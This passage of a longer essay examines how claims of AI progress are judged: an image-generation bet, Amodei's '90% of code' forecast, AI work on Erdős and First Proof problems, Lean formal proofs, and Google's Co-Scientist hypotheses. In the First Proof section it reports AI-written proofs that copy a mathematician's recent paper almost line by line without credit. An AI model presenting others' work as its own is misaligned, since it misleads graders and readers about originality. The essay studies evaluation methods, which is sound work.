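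The terms were also more generous than "every particular" suggests, because the model had ten tries at each prompt. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any one picture right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting at least one of ten pictures right is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five prompts, which would win the bet for Alexander, is about 77%. If only the first picture for each prompt counted, that chance would be less than 1%.

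### A victory after three months

Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had already won the bet. He had tried several newer models, and by his count Google's Imagen got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots in the prompts. The robot with the basketball did not look much like a farmer, but he accepted it because it was "wearing a little hat" and because the original bet had not asked for a robot.

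He had been stricter with DALL-E 2 on the same prompt, rejecting a farmer who stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. He was also strict with Parti, another Google model. It passed two prompts and got a third right only in its eleventh picture, which he did not count.

Many readers objected to the announcement. Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI models, then showed the Imagen pictures to ten of its raters. Nine accepted the best cat picture. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because some saw a globe where the bell should have been. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge concluded that Imagen had clearly passed only one prompt and that the bet should continue.

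Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody put the bell on the llama's tail. One person saw it around the neck and another saw it hanging from the snout. Nobody recognised the factory in the cat picture either, and people thought the robot and the cat were on a stage or a countertop. Knowing the prompt probably helped the other raters see a factory. Imagen might have scored zero if a picture had to convey every detail to someone who had not read the prompt, but that rule would be too harsh for settling the bet, because people leave things out when they describe a picture.

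In another test, 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the robot prompts without knowing which model made which pictures. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, one of which was the farmer prompt. Alexander had counted that prompt as a pass for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2. He used different DALL-E 2 pictures, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that he graded the model that would win him the bet more leniently.

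Alexander had taken Imagen's result as a sign that AI was progressing faster than expected. After seeing Surge's findings, he retracted his claim to have won, added it to his list of mistakes and apologised to Vitor, in a notice copied on Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen* page.

### The question for 2023

Edwin Chen, who ran Surge, was now the unofficial referee. In December 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, which would resolve Yes only if a model won "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The combined prediction of its 85 forecasters was 90%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander later gave a figure of 62% for prediction markets.

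In January 2024 Surge AI reported how five of its raters had judged pictures from DALL-E 3 and Midjourney. All 50 of Midjourney's pictures failed. Nine of DALL-E 3's ten pictures passed for the cat prompt, and two of ten passed for the farmer prompt. DALL-E 3 never put a bell on the llama's tail or a key in the raven's mouth, so the result depended on the remaining prompt, the one with the astronaut and the fox.

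Two of the ten pictures for that prompt came close. Surge asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe both. In the first picture they saw a fox floating beside the astronaut, and one noticed its red lipstick. In the second they saw the astronaut holding the fox, but one person described a cherry in its mouth and another a tongue sticking out. The question resolved No, which gave a 90% forecast a Brier score of 0.81. If the raters had accepted either picture, DALL-E 3 would have passed three prompts and the score would have been 0.01.

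Some people on the prediction markets were furious with Chen, but he had applied the terms as written, which required the astronaut to be holding the fox and the fox to be wearing lipstick. Surge had also been strict in 2022, before the question opened, so forecasters could have allowed for that. One wrong forecast isn't enough to conclude that they were overconfident.

### The win in 2025

By December 2024, someone else thought the bet could be settled. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Google's newer model with four of the five prompts after only four pictures each. Alexander counted three, because he saw no lipstick on the fox, but three would still have won the bet. He tried to reach Chen for confirmation, got no answer and decided to let the bet run its full term.

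On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o for him. It got all five right on the first try.

| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge's raters | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge's raters | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 |
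| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander, looking back | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won". He was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. That was slightly lenient, but a grader who called the ball orange would still have passed four of the five prompts. A model that got one picture in ten right would pass all five prompts at the first attempt only once in 100,000 tries, so GPT-4o did far better than the terms required. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some of the pictures right "by coincidence".

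Vitor conceded but complained, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, that Alexander had changed the terms slightly to get around the models' limits, announced a victory, retracted it and announced another, all without consulting him. Alexander said Vitor was right and apologised. In his victory post he had written that "we agreed" to let robots stand in for people. The robots no longer mattered in 2025, because newer models could draw people, but in 2022 Vitor would have lost $100 on a test he had not agreed to.

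The bet also gave Alexander more time than he first thought he would need. He had expected the problems to go away within "a few months", but by Surge's count the best model it tested was still one prompt short after 19 months. He won the bet even though progress was much slower than he had predicted.

### What the bet did not settle

Alexander opened his victory post by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but said that passing a few chosen prompts was not mastery. Marcus called this a "motte and bailey", in which someone proves a modest claim and then declares victory on a much larger one.

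He had two main arguments. The first was that the test might be contaminated, because the five prompts had been public for three years and companies could have trained their models on them or on similar pictures. The second was that GPT-4o still failed on other prompts. When he asked for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, the model made mistakes four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

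Alexander replied that GPT-4o could easily handle new prompts of about the same difficulty, and linked to an example. Marcus himself had found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. So memorising the five prompts is unlikely to explain the result, though a sealed set of new prompts would have been a better test than examples picked by either side.

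On Marcus's other point, Alexander said his post had already admitted that GPT-4o still failed on harder prompts. He had asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline and a raven with a key, and the model had got some of it wrong. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected better planning to solve the problem.

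The two men therefore agreed on most of the facts. GPT-4o could combine a few objects correctly but made mistakes when there were more or when their parts were unusual. Marcus was right that this is not mastery, but the result counts against Vitor's original view that the problem would last until AI was far more capable in general.

Marcus offered a new bet, predicting that counterexamples would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027. That wording would make the bet hard for him to lose. If a model gets 99% of prompts right, someone who tries 200 has an 87% chance of finding at least one failure. To test his claim fairly, he and an opponent would have to agree on how many prompts he could try, how complicated they could be and how many failures he would need to win.

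### "90 percent of the code"

On 10 March 2025, while answering a question about jobs, Amodei said that in three to six months we would be in a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that within twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. The 90% prediction therefore had to come true by 10 September 2025.

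He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took it to be "all the code produced", and The Information still read it that way six months later. The context favours this reading, because he was discussing employment in general and went on to say that AI would take over people's tasks in every industry. But he introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", so he could have meant only code written by Anthropic and its customers.

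He also didn't say how to measure the share. Lines are easy to count but vary widely in value. If AI writes 950 routine lines and an engineer writes the 50 difficult ones, AI has written 95% of the code but perhaps less than half of what made the program work. The share also depends on when someone counts, because AI may draft several versions of a function before an engineer merges one into the company's shared code, and many useful scripts run once and are never merged.

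Finally, AI can write 90% of the code on some of a company's teams but far less across the whole company. Suppose ten teams produce equal amounts of code. If AI writes 90% of the code on three teams and 33% on the other seven, it writes about 50% of the company's code.

### Amodei's defence and Redwood's verdict

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. He complained that people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. The complaint was fair against anyone who argued that way, since he had said in March that programmers would still have work to do. But it does not show that the prediction came true, and 70% would fall short of it.

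He went further in October, telling Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first statement more widely than the second.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published that month by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, judged the prediction false even when read charitably as being about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams but only about 50% across the company. If all useful code counted, including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

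Redwood had talked to Anthropic employees but had no access to a company-wide count, so its 50% is an informed estimate. It also had to decide after the deadline which code to count. For example, it left out code that models write during their training but included code that people produced only because AI made it easy to write. These choices seem reasonable, and the second favors Amodei's prediction.

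Redwood also estimated how far off Amodei's forecast was. It read "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. Redwood's author had expected the prediction to fail and claimed a little over one "bit" of credit for this, which means giving failure slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did, or somewhat above 70%. By those numbers, Amodei's forecast was not terrible. Redwood was more troubled that he later said it had come true. Anthropic had an incentive to suggest that AI was advancing quickly, and Redwood wanted any future figure to appear in an official document that explained what it covered.

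### Anthropic's later figures

Some of the press had already declared the prediction fulfilled. In January 2026, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) called it "an operational reality". The article described a prediction about production code within six months, but judged it by the software behind Claude ten months later.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a more precise figure for Claude's share of merged code: more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gave a higher figure, which fits a broader count that includes scripts and experimental code.

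Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing became public in October. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reported the 90% as a share of Claude's own code. According to the amended filing, quoted in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions across the whole company in September 2026. A company can face legal action over false statements in such a filing, so this is much better evidence than a remark in an interview. "Contributions" could still mean something slightly different from the merged code in the June report.

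Claude can write 90% of a team's code without engineers writing any less by hand than before. For example, a team that writes 1,000 lines a day by hand reaches 90% by adding 9,000 from Claude. According to the filing, Anthropic's average daily volume of code per engineer from July to September was over 45 times the 2024 level. Even if engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, Claude's share would be about 98%.

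An increase in lines of code can also overstate the increase in useful work. Anthropic warned in June that an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the work directly. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. About 90% of the work was done in "collaboration" with Claude, which includes Claude doing large chunks of a task under close direction. Someone who wants the prediction to be about work can therefore choose either 26% or 90%.

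The table applies each reading to the figures for three periods. Only the first column is relevant to whether the prediction came true on time, and it allows a month past the deadline.

| Reading of the prediction | September–October 2025 | May 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, at every company | False | No figure | No figure |
| Merged code, across Anthropic | False (about 50%) | Probably false (over 80%) | True if "contributions" means merged code (over 90%) |
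| Merged code, on some Anthropic teams | True | True | True |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Possibly true | True (over 90%) | True |
| All code drafted at Anthropic, used or not | Probably true | Probably true | Probably true |
| Research and development led by Claude | False | False | False (26%) |
| Research and development done with Claude | No figure | No figure | About true (roughly 90%) |

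Nobody has published a count of drafted code, so the verdict on that reading is an inference. Such a count would include every version that engineers threw away and the large amounts of code that models write during training, so AI would almost certainly reach 90%. The reading about some teams is nearly as easy to satisfy, because one enthusiastic team would be enough.

Most people who heard "90 percent of the code" would have taken it to mean all code, or at least all the code at one company. The prediction missed its deadline on both readings. If "contributions" means merged code, Anthropic probably passed 90% between May and September 2026, about 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke. He had predicted six months at most, so progress ran at between a third and two-fifths of the predicted pace. Redwood's guess of 9 to 15 months was closer but perhaps also too early. If Amodei had specified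 lines merged across Anthropic in September 2025, a count of those lines could have settled the matter that autumn.

His twelve-month prediction is harder to mark wrong. He had said that by March 2026 we "may" be in a world where AI writes essentially all of the code. Anthropic's figure two months after that date was just over 80% of its merged code, well short of "essentially all". But "may" allows for that, and Redwood criticised people who had quoted him as if he hadn't used the word.

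## When an AI system is said to have solved an open mathematical problem

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president of science, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all ten had been open for decades. Paul Erdős was a twentieth-century mathematician who posed more than a thousand questions and conjectures. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that marks each one as open or solved. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. Weil deleted the post.

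Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he has not seen a paper solving the problem, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). At the end of that month, the label applied to 685 of the site's 1,105 problems. Weil took it to mean that nobody had solved them.

The people who did the searches had described them accurately. In *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, Howlett (2026) recounts that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing the site one evening and thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found solutions to nine more problems the same way. Their colleague Sébastien Bubeck posted that the model had "solved" problem 339, in quotation marks, by finding that someone had solved it 20 years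 earlier. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which credited GPT-5 with solving ten problems when it had found published solutions to all ten and solved none itself.

OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later described the work as finding previously published solutions. This was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved.

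The October episode is an example of bad grading, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do, because AI systems have since proved major open results themselves. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry; *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites the announcement. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with a machine-checked proof.

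### What "solved" can mean

Someone who says that an AI system has solved an open problem is usually claiming that the proof is correct, that it proves what the poser of the problem meant, that it is new, and that people contributed little. The last two claims were false for GPT-5's ten answers, which pointed to proofs that mathematicians had already published.

Each claim needs a different kind of check. A specialist, or sometimes a computer, can check a proof line by line. Working out what Erdős meant takes someone who knows his papers and the conventions of his field. To judge how much people contributed, a grader needs the full record of prompts and replies. Nobody can fully establish that a proof is new, because an earlier one may be in a paper that nobody has checked.

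The risk of missing earlier work is large. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, sorts AI results on Erdős problems by human involvement and by whether comparable work already existed. People later found comparable earlier work for about three in ten of the results that needed little human help and had no known precedent when they appeared, and that share can only rise as they keep looking.

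### Seven hundred problems listed as open

In December 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many answers passed each check.

Aletheia's built-in checker, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers. Mathematicians, most of them working outside their own specialities, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. The team eventually gave firm verdicts on 200 of the 212 and found the other 12 too ambiguous to mark. It judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one, so only 13 correctly answered the question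 he intended.

| What counts as a success | Answers | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's own checker accepted the answer | 212 | 30% |
| Mathematicians found the answer technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| The answer also addressed the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| The team also knew of no earlier solution | 4 | 0.6% |
| The answer also settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

At one stage the team believed that nine of the 13 were new. An earlier version of the paper counted five as apparently new and eight as already in the literature, and by 5 February 2026 the count was four apparently new and nine already in the literature. The number of new results fell because the team had difficulty sorting out the literature, not because of mistakes in the proofs.

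The percentages show how much the rule matters, but they are not success rates. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 include solutions Aletheia looked up, and that the 700 include problems that were never really open. People graded only the answers Aletheia's checker had passed, so nobody knows how many good answers it rejected.

Many of the 50 misdirected answers arose because Aletheia wasn't given the definitions on Bloom's site. For example, mathematicians use "convolution" for more than one operation, and a problem that is hard under one meaning can be trivial under another. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left something out.

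Problem 654 is an example that a reader can check. The question is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on the same circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with half the points on the vertical axis, at heights 3^k and −3^k for a range of values of k, and half on the horizontal axis, at 2^j and −2^j. Any point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2^j and −2^j, so the n/2 points on the horizontal axis give only n/4 different distances. The other points on its own axis give fewer than n/2, so the total is less than three-quarters of n. The same argument works for points on the horizontal axis.

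No four of these points lie on a circle. A circle crosses a straight line at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each axis. By a standard theorem about chords, a product of powers of 3 would then have to equal a product of powers of 2, which is impossible here.

This fully answers the question as stated on Bloom's site. But in other papers Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, and half the points in Aletheia's example lie on one. Aletheia attempted that version too and got it wrong. The team therefore counted 654 as a partial solution, although a lenient grader could have cited the site's wording to claim a full one.

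Some of the nine solutions already in the literature were hard to find. Two mathematicians had answered problem 1089 in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 397 was a variant of one set in 2012 to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The team found no sign of copying in Aletheia's reasoning logs, so the model seems to have worked out both answers without looking them up. But logs can't rule out that a model absorbed a solution during training, a risk Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism".

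They also said that none of the four that seemed new would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises for someone who knew the literature. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

### Problem 728 and its two answers

Problem 728 is about factorials, where n! means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides exactly into n! × (a + b − n)!. If a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, for instance, the first product is 720 and the second is 1,440, so the division is exact and the gap is 2.

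Without a further condition, the problem is trivial. If b equals n, both products are a! × n!, so the division always works and the gap is a, which can be any size. Erdős can't have meant that, but the wording on the site left his intended question unclear.

Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Kevin Barreto, who also worked on the Gemini study, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had turned it into a formal proof that a computer could check. The proof settled one reading of the problem. Participants on the site's forum discussed which reading Erdős had intended and agreed to call the proof a partial result.

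The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be upgraded to handle the version the forum had settled on. It replied that it could, and Aristotle produced the new proof on 6 January. The proof shows that for any positive constants C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and ½, there are infinitely many examples with a gap between C₁ log n and C₂ log n and with both a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n. The upper limit of (1 − ε)n rules out the trivial case in which b equals n.

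The forum participants chose a version of the problem that the first proof did not cover, and they did so before the second proof existed, so the second proof had to meet a condition set beforehand. If they had instead accepted the first proof and decided that Erdős must have intended that proof's reading of the problem, that would have been lenient retrospective matching. Their choice was still partly a judgement, because they had already seen the first argument and could not ask Erdős.

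Even that version can be disputed, because "how large" doesn't clearly define what would count as a solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), noted that the same method allows much larger gaps, up to exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c. A grader who wanted to know the largest possible gap could still call the problem open.

The proof appears to be new, though its method is close to older work. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. For each prime p, the question then largely depends on how many carries occur when adding m to itself in base p. The proof shows that a single m can produce enough carries for every relevant prime. Carl Pomerance had used similar ideas in a 2015 paper. A forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was said to have solved searched for one here and found nothing.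 But on 11 January, Pomerance said he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument, and he then did so.

Participants also briefly disputed whether the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation. Barreto said it did not, and Tao vouched for the result as autonomous. Sothanaphan calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully solved by AI on its own. That is fair if "on its own" refers only to the proof, since people still chose the problem, decided what it meant and asked the model to try again.

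### Expert graders on the same proofs

When a problem is new, graders can ask the person who posed it what it means. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already proved the answers and kept them encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. They had not set formal grading rules, and experts soon disagreed.

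Google's team reported in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Chervonyi and colleagues, 2026) that Aletheia had solved six of the ten problems. The team counted a problem as solved if most of its experts said so, and the experts disagreed on problem 8. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had at least three mathematicians judge each solution without knowing which system had written it, and accepted a solution only if all of them agreed it was correct. Their panel accepted five of Aletheia's six solutions and split on the other. Of the ten solutions released from OpenAI's GPT-5.2R, the panel unanimously accepted three and rejected three, and it split on four. GPT-5.2R therefore solved three problems if every expert must accept the solution, or seven if one is enough.

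Experts can disagree about whether a single sentence makes a proof incorrect. In the Gemini study, five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof of problem 1051, which said that "standard comparison theorems" implied the next step. Four thought this was standard enough to leave unexplained. The fifth thought it too loose and marked the proof incorrect. They still disagreed after discussing it. The team used a proof from another run in its paper and published both proofs.

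The First Proof organisers wrote down grading rules for their second batch of ten problems, which they gave to four AI systems in May and June (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They recruited 30 specialists, hid the systems' identities behind animal names and had two or three people referee each solution. Referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mistake counted as minor if the referee was so confident another expert could fix it that nobody would need to check the correction.

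Zhao and colleagues asked their own panel to grade the four systems using the same pass mark. The costs they list match those of the official runs, so the panel probably saw the same solutions.

| System | Official referees, flawless only | Official referees, all passes | Zhao and colleagues' panel, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 5 | 3 |
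| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the solutions were the same, the two sets of graders must have disagreed about at least five of them. The official referees put ProofCouncil one problem ahead of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while the other panel put it four ahead. The official verdicts deserve more weight because Zhao and colleagues had developed a rival system, to which their panel gave eight passes. But the experts graded differently despite blinding and a shared pass mark.

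Some of the remaining freedom came from the questions. In problem 3, a set of weights adds up to 1, and each weight is kept with probability p. For which values of p is there always a chance of at least p that the kept weights total p or more? The mathematicians who set the problem had proved this for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspected that proving it for every p up to ⅓ might be as hard as a conjecture that has not been fully proved in almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved the claim for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every value between ⅓ and 1 except ½.

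All three referees were impressed by ProofCouncil's new material and gave it a pass. Yet neither its answer nor the human one covers every p, so a rule requiring a complete answer would have failed both. The referees rejected Momus's answer, which proved only the already known cases p = 1/k and wrongly claimed that there were no others apart from p = 0. They were evidently judging how much correct mathematics each answer added, which is reasonable, but the question had no clear criterion for when it was solved.

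The grades also measured correctness far more than originality. Richard Schwartz had set problem 2, and some solutions followed a recent paper of his almost line by line, even reusing his labels, without crediting him. They passed because the organisers had told referees to give any correct, comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human author would have been flagged for plagiarism. The score of "six out of ten" therefore counts acceptable proofs, whether or not they were original.

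### What a Lean proof settles

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the ones before it. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, nobody has to debate whether a step was "standard" enough to skip. Barreto later wrote the solution to problem 1051 in Lean. This settles that the result is true, but not whether the fifth mathematician was too strict about the first write-up.

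A grader still has to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step or add their own axioms. When Zhao and colleagues tested systems in Lean, they rejected any proof that used "sorry" or relied on extra axioms written for the project.

Lean's kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches what mathematicians meant. If someone had written problem 728 in Lean without upper limits on a and b, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a few lines using the trivial case b = n. Lean also can't check whether a proof is new or how much a person helped.

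The reviewers for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with formal statements, considered Vaught's conjecture but left it out because the formal statement they had found follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis. The conjecture is about how many different countable structures can satisfy a given theory in logic. In the simple version they had found, that number is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, is that no size exists between those two. Anyone who assumes it can therefore prove this version without learning anything about theories or structures.

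Erdős made such a mistake himself in a 1995 paper, where he misstated problem 75, about infinite graphs, though he had stated it correctly elsewhere. Bloom's site accurately copied the flawed version. Aletheia answered that version correctly, and the Gemini team learned that it was the wrong question only after consulting outside experts. A Lean proof of the flawed version would have been valid, but it would not have answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

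A formal statement can still be an excellent resolution criterion if experts agree on it before anyone attempts a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of such statements, includes easier variants and special cases alongside the open problems. If someone disproves a variant that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. These variants work like decoys, because their answers are already known and a wrong result can expose a faulty criterion.

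Writing a formal statement takes expert time, and some questions are hard to put in that form. "How large can the gap be?" has to become a claim about a specific size before Lean can check a proof, and whoever chooses that size decides how strong a result must be to count as an answer.

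## AI research ideas matched to later discoveries

A computer can check a proof against a formal statement, but deciding whether a research idea matches a discovery takes judgement. One such judgement made headlines in February 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had asked Co-Scientist, a new AI system from Google, a question his team had already answered in unpublished work, and its top answer matched theirs. Other researchers have since compared large numbers of AI-generated ideas with later papers. The success rates depend heavily on how close a match has to be and how much help the model gets.

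### A question with an unpublished answer

Penadés studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. His team wanted to know how one family of them, cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), had spread to so many species of bacteria. These elements can form a protein shell for their DNA, but they also use tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to get into new cells. The team found that the elements take tails from different phages. In a BBC report quoted by Slashdot, Penadés compared the tails to keys that let the bacteria's DNA move from home to home.

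The team designed its question around these unpublished experiments, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. It asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could spread across bacterial species and gave it some background, including a paper the team had published in 2023. Co-Scientist is a set of AI agents, built on Google's Gemini model, that search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates. After two days, the top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs use the tails of diverse phages to reach a wider range of hosts.

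Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, assessed the five hypotheses that Co-Scientist ranked highest and reported that the top one matched the mechanism they had confirmed. The people who made the discovery therefore graded the hypotheses, together with Google staff, and they knew the answer. But the test was strict in one way, because Co-Scientist's own ranking kept the team from choosing whichever of the five fitted best and calling it the system's answer.

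### What the 2023 paper had revealed

The BBC reported that the hypothesis "had not been published anywhere else", but the 2023 paper was about how cf-PICIs take tails from phages to spread. *Google AI* (2025), a blog post, relays the critic David Gerard's complaint that the system had received a version of the hypothesis and that the BBC left this out.

When the team wrote the 2023 paper, they thought cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it missed this supposed limit, which had held the researchers back.

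Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and said the system had put them together. He also thought the other four hypotheses made sense. One was an idea his team had never considered, and they began working on it.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts, and the value of the match depends on which part of the mechanism the hypothesis had to get right. Co-Scientist had a paper saying that cf-PICIs use phage tails. Its hypothesis also proposed that a variety of tails lets them reach more hosts. The finding about loose tails overturned what the team had believed in 2023, but the summary of the hypothesis in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) does not mention them. If the rule had required only "phage tails", a system could have passed by repeating the main finding of the paper it had received.

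Some invented figures show how much the paper could matter. Suppose a system with real insight would put diverse tails first 80% of the time, and a system without insight but with the 2023 paper would do so 50% of the time. A match would then be only 1.6 times as likely with insight as without it. If neither system had the paper, and the one without insight put diverse tails first only 2% of the time, a match could be up to 40 times as likely with insight. Asking the question many times, with and without the paper, would help replace these guesses with measurements.

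Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* introduces the case by noting that the team took most of a decade to work out the mechanism. Comparing that with Co-Scientist's two days is unfair because the team's years of work included the research behind the 2023 paper and the experiments that tested the idea. Co-Scientist started from that paper and did no experiments.

In their 2026 paper, Gottweis and colleagues still wrote that the system had "only minimal background information" and that its hypothesis "precisely matched" the discovery. They did not mention in that passage that the background included a paper about stealing tails. They also describe running Co-Scientist on 203 research goals by early February 2025, but report only this one match with an unpublished finding. Such a match is possible only when somebody already has the answer, so the success rate is not one in 203. To judge the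 success, a reader would need to know how many other tests of this kind Google tried.

### Drug candidates in the laboratory

Researchers can test an idea by experiment instead of comparing two texts, but the experiment still needs a rule for what counts as success. Co-Scientist also proposed existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. A clinical trial had already tested one of the three, binimetinib, in patients with this leukaemia, with limited success.

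The team then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease and tested three. Only one, KIRA6, worked well. It halved the viability of a control line of cells without leukaemia at a concentration of 180 nanomolar, and of the four leukaemia lines at 10, 144, 870 and 1,750 nanomolar.

All four cell lines count as hits if KIRA6 only has to inhibit leukaemia cells. Two count if it has to do so at a lower concentration than in the control cells, and one counts if that concentration has to be at most half as high. The stricter rules better reflect whether the drug could help a patient, because a drug that harms healthy cells first is little use. Gerard objected to Google's work on liver fibrosis for a different reason, saying that scientists had already studied the supposedly new drugs for that use.

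### One idea against 27,589 papers

A few chosen cases cannot provide a success rate. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, tried to measure one by comparing 200 AI-generated ideas with 27,589 papers about AI from June 2023 to December 2025. Meta's Llama 3.3 generated all the ideas. It based half of them on a starting paper and its own search of earlier literature, and the other half on only a topic, such as diffusion models.

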